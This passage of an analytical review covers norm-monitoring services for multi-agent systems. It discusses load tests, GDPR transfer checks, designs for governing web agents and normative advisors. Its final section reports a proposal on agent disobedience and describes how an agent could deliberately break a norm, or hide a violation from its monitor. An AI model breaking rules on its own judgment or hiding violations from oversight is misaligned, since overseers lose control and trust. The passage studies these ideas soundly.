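| 50 | 1.82 | 0.0364 | 10 agents, 5 each | 1.80 | 0.0360 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.0240 | 10 agents, 10 each | 2.44 | 0.0244 |
| 250 | 3.49 | 0.0140 | 25 agents, 10 each | 4.38 | 0.0175 |

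The paper's tables give no unit of time, and its text reports the time per query in milliseconds, but the figures make much more sense as seconds. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 0.546 milliseconds would put the server at most 55 kilometres from the laptop, even if the server did its work instantly. Each query also has to pass through a web server, a job queue and a solver. The rest of the arithmetic here relies on the inference that the figures are in seconds.

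On that reading, the service handled 250 queries in about three and a half seconds, only about six times as long as it took to handle two. Padget, De Vos and Page conclude that the network takes more time than the queries themselves, so a larger batch spreads a mostly fixed delay over more queries. They may be right, but they did not time the same queries on the server alone, which would have separated network time from query time. A fixed network delay also can't explain the whole pattern. If it did, each extra query would add the same amount of time once all 12 workers were busy. Instead, each extra query added about 0.024 seconds between 25 and 50 queries, but only about 0.007 between 100 and 250.

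Splitting the queries among agents made little difference at 50 and 100 queries. At 250 queries, it added about a quarter to the total time. In that run, agents had all their answers after 2.48 seconds on average, while the slowest waited until the end of the run.

The figure of 0.014 seconds per query measures throughput, and an agent waiting for one answer would wait much longer. Two queries took 0.546 seconds, so a single answer probably takes between a quarter and half a second. That is fast enough for a tender that stays open for a week, but slow for a character in a video game.

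The queries in the batch test presumably did not depend on one another, since the laptop sent them together. In a live system, each action has to start from the state that the previous one produced, so one institution can't process 250 separate actions in parallel. Sent one at a time, they would take between one and a little over two minutes. A platform could put several actions into one query, but its agents would then learn how the norms apply only after the whole group had been processed. The 12 workers would help more with hypothetical questions, or with several institutions that process the same action, like the two that Alice needs permits from.

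### What the authors did not test

The build shows that the pattern can work, but it connected only one agent platform to one norm language. Testing the claim that a developer can replace either one by changing only the connecting code would require a second platform or a second norm language.

The tests also had no baseline. The authors' group had earlier connected an institution to Jason through direct system calls, and comparing the two arrangements would have shown how much time the web service adds. The authors don't report how many rules or names the test institution had, and solving time can grow quickly with both. Timing started with the first query, so the results exclude the creation of the model and its instance. A platform has to repeat part of that set-up whenever a new name joins the system.

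Padget, De Vos and Page say they demonstrate scalability. However, they kept the number of workers at 12 throughout, so the tests don't show whether more workers would let the service handle more queries. They describe the service's capacity as a separate engineering problem.

The simulated agents only sent queries and made no decisions. Alice is the only agent in the paper that acts on the norms, and she was written to obey them. Nobody ran the same group of agents with and without the deontic commentary and counted the violations, so the paper offers no evidence that agents behave better when they receive it.

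### The plan for policy simulation

Padget, De Vos and Page named three next steps: spreading deontic sensors across more computers, using them in agent-based simulation, and finding a shared vocabulary for the data. In April 2019, Padget presented a plan for the first two at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). This plan is the most direct later use of the pattern described here.

An agent-based simulation models a population by running a program for each member. According to the abstract in BSC's *Severo Ochoa Research Seminar*, a policy designer needs to try out different policies, alone and in combination, on different populations. With a separate norm service, the designer could keep the same simulated factories and treatment plants, attach a stricter discharge policy, and compare the results. If the rules were part of each factory's program, every change of policy would require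 rewriting those programs.

Padget proposed four changes for a supercomputer:

- PyCOMPSs, a tool for running Python programs in parallel, would replace the job queue.
- A conventional programming interface would replace the web interface.
- The simulation's controller would send actions to InstAL and publish the interpretations for agents to perceive.
- The agents' own reasoning would have to take these percepts into account.

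The second change removes the web access that had set the 2018 pattern apart from earlier systems. The load tests suggest that the web service was too slow for large simulations. If 1,000 agents each act 1,000 times, the service would need almost four hours to handle the million actions, even at the best measured rate, and a study that varies several parameters has to repeat the simulation many times. Padget also warned that supercomputers handle large numbers of small tasks inefficiently, and a norm query is a small task.

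The slides present this as a plan and report no results from a supercomputer. They list safer AI, explainable AI and human accountability among the reasons to model policies, but do not develop an argument for any of them. Padget closed with open questions, including how to certify a policy model, how others could find one to re-use, and how to record its states for an audit. Certification and re-use were among the benefits hoped for in the 2018 paper, a year earlier.

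### Checking data transfers

The third step, a shared vocabulary, led to work on data protection law. In *ODRL policy modelling and compliance checking* (2019), De Vos, Kirrane and colleagues extended ODRL, the web's policy language, to express parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. They then expressed the same rules in InstAL, which checked whether a company's plans complied.

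In their example, a company wants to send personal data from Ireland to its American branch to generate recommendations. Article 46 of the GDPR allows such a transfer if people have enforceable rights and legal remedies and the company provides one of several safeguards. The company declares the rights and remedies but no safeguard. InstAL reports that the transfer is prohibited, lists the conditions the company meets, and names five safeguards it lacks. When the researchers add one of them, binding corporate rules, the transfer becomes permitted.

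This explanation is more useful than a bare prohibition, and Alice's percepts contained nothing like it. It could still mislead someone who doesn't know the law, because the output lists all five safeguards as missing when any one of them would be enough.

The program relies on what the company declares and does not verify that a safeguard exists, because De Vos and colleagues assume that the company wants to comply and is looking for guidance. They guarantee correct answers only if the model is correct. They left automatic translation of a broader set of GDPR articles from ODRL into InstAL for future work.

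The project used InstAL but not a deontic sensor. Its model contains a single action, which starts a check, and does not track the behaviour of any agents over time. De Vos and colleagues cite the 2018 paper only when discussing future work, where they suggest that an ODRL description could help people find a suitable norm service on the web.

### Four ways to put an institution on the web

The 2018 paper is also cited in work on the web's architecture. After a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in February 2023, six researchers, including Padget, compared ways of governing agents on the web. In *Governing Agents on the Web*, Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues cite *Deontic Sensors* for an example of an institution that works as a server, answering requests from agents. This is slightly inaccurate, because in the 2018 design the platform sends the requests.

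Their example is the allocation of donated organs. A hospital that needs an organ asks other hospitals, receives offers, and confirms or rejects each one. One norm forbids it to accept an organ if it has already been offered a better match. The institution may reject later requests from a hospital that breaks this norm. To confirm or reject an offer, a hospital also needs a certificate from the institution. The four designs differ in how much the institution can see and do.

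| Design | What the institution does | Can it change norms at run time? | Does it keep state? | Can it sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only server | Publishes norms that agents look up | Yes | No | No |
| Read-write server | Issues a certificate for each decision and records it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| Proxy | Passes on all messages between hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing or stopping a message |
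| Servient | Takes part as an agent that can both make and answer requests | Yes | Depends on the system | Depends on the other agents |

Charpenay and colleagues describe how the read-write server sanctions a hospital, but their summary table gives it only two of the three abilities. This is probably because the table covers only what a type of component guarantees. Refusing a hospital a certificate punishes it only if the other hospitals insist on seeing one.

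A read-write server could also miss violations of the organ norm. It detects an offer when a hospital asks for a certificate to accept or reject it. If a hospital never answered the better offer, the server might not detect that offer. A proxy would, because every message passes through it, but it also concentrates the most control in one place.

The servient makes the institution accountable but no longer guarantees control. Because the institution is itself an agent, a hospital that doesn't receive an organ in time can question it, dispute its version of the facts and perhaps get the norms revised, none of which the 2018 percepts allow.

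Charpenay and colleagues do not place the deontic sensor in their scheme. It seems closest to the read-write server, since a client submits events and reads the state that follows. A client can also change the norms by creating a new model. But the service leaves the platform to keep track of the current state and apply any sanctions. If the platform used the service's answers to block actions, the service and platform together would work much like a proxy.

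The 2023 paper is a proposal, and its authors describe the result as a minimum viable product "on paper". Padget co-wrote this paper and the GDPR study, so these citations don't show that an independent group adopted the pattern.

### Advisors that keep state

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam divided the work in a similar way, using different tools. In *A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS* (2022), an agent delegates its reasoning about norms to a "normative advisor". The advisor is built like a BDI agent, but a norm reasoner for the language eFLINT replaces its beliefs. The chapter's review of related work discusses several earlier designs but not the deontic sensor, so the only connection is that the two designs are similar.

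The chapter's example is a market. A buyer starts an advisor and tells it about an offer from a seller. When the buyer accepts and the seller confirms, the advisor works out that the buyer now has a duty to pay and the seller has a duty to deliver. It notifies the buyer, which adopts paying as a goal. If the buyer has the money, it pays and reports this, and the duty to pay ends. The researchers describe a second plan for a buyer that can't afford to pay, such as borrowing from another agent, but did not implement it.

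An advisor stores the current institutional state, whereas a deontic sensor leaves that to the platform. The advisor can also undo an update if the agent learns that an observation was wrong, or try out an action and then reverse it. This removes some of the bookkeeping that could lead a Jason platform to continue from the wrong state.

The larger difference is who reports the events. A deontic sensor receives them from the platform, so every agent gets an interpretation of the same record. An advisor may belong to a single agent, which decides what events to report to it. Two traders who follow the same norms could therefore disagree about whether a payment is due, because they have seen different events. The researchers regard this as an advantage for simulating societies, where people do disagree about such things. It would be a drawback for a regulator, since an agent could choose not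 to report a violation to its advisor. For markets with uncooperative traders, the researchers suggest adding an authority with its own advisors that can warn or ban traders who don't pay.

eFLINT also offers a partial remedy for one weakness of InstAL, which treats any unrecorded fact as false. An eFLINT designer can mark certain types of fact as open, and if the reasoner needs such a fact and doesn't have it, it reports an error and leaves the state unchanged. An agent would then know that information was missing, where InstAL might have given it an unintended prohibition. The market example demonstrates that the architecture runs, but like the 2018 paper, the chapter does not measure whether agents comply more often.

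### Violations with a reason

More recent work asks what an institution should do after it has detected a violation. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that detection is not enough, because an intelligent agent should sometimes break a norm on purpose. They distinguish four types of disobedience and propose a different response to each:

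- Direct disobedience: a driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner and counts on not being caught. The institution sanctions it.
- Justified exception: the taxi speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The institution waives the fine.
- Civil disobedience: activists openly post images that a social media platform bans, because they want the rule changed. The institution sanctions them but records the protest as a sign that the rule may need reform.
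- Trolling: a car always exceeds the limit because its owner wants to show off being rich enough to ignore the law. The institution sanctions this and disregards it when considering reform.

The institution observes agents from outside, as in the Bath design, and needs no information about their internal workings. Slavkovik and colleagues chose this approach partly so that their proposal could also apply to agentic AI. They did not build a system, because they thought a toy example in a narrow domain would teach them little more than analysis would.

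They also mention recent research on using large language models to detect violations. Such a monitor might avoid the vocabulary problem, since a language model can treat "dumping" waste water and "discharging" it as the same act, while an InstAL model matches only the exact name. But designers would lose a safeguard. They can search an InstAL model for any sequence of events, up to a chosen length, that breaks a required property, but they have no comparable way to search every judgement a language model might produce.

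If the platform reported only speed, a deontic sensor would miss the difference between the three cars in these examples. The service would give the same interpretation for each, because they differ only in their reasons for speeding. A designer could add an event for declaring an emergency and a rule that permits speeding after it. The institution would then need some way to check the declaration, or any car could falsely declare an emergency in order to speed.
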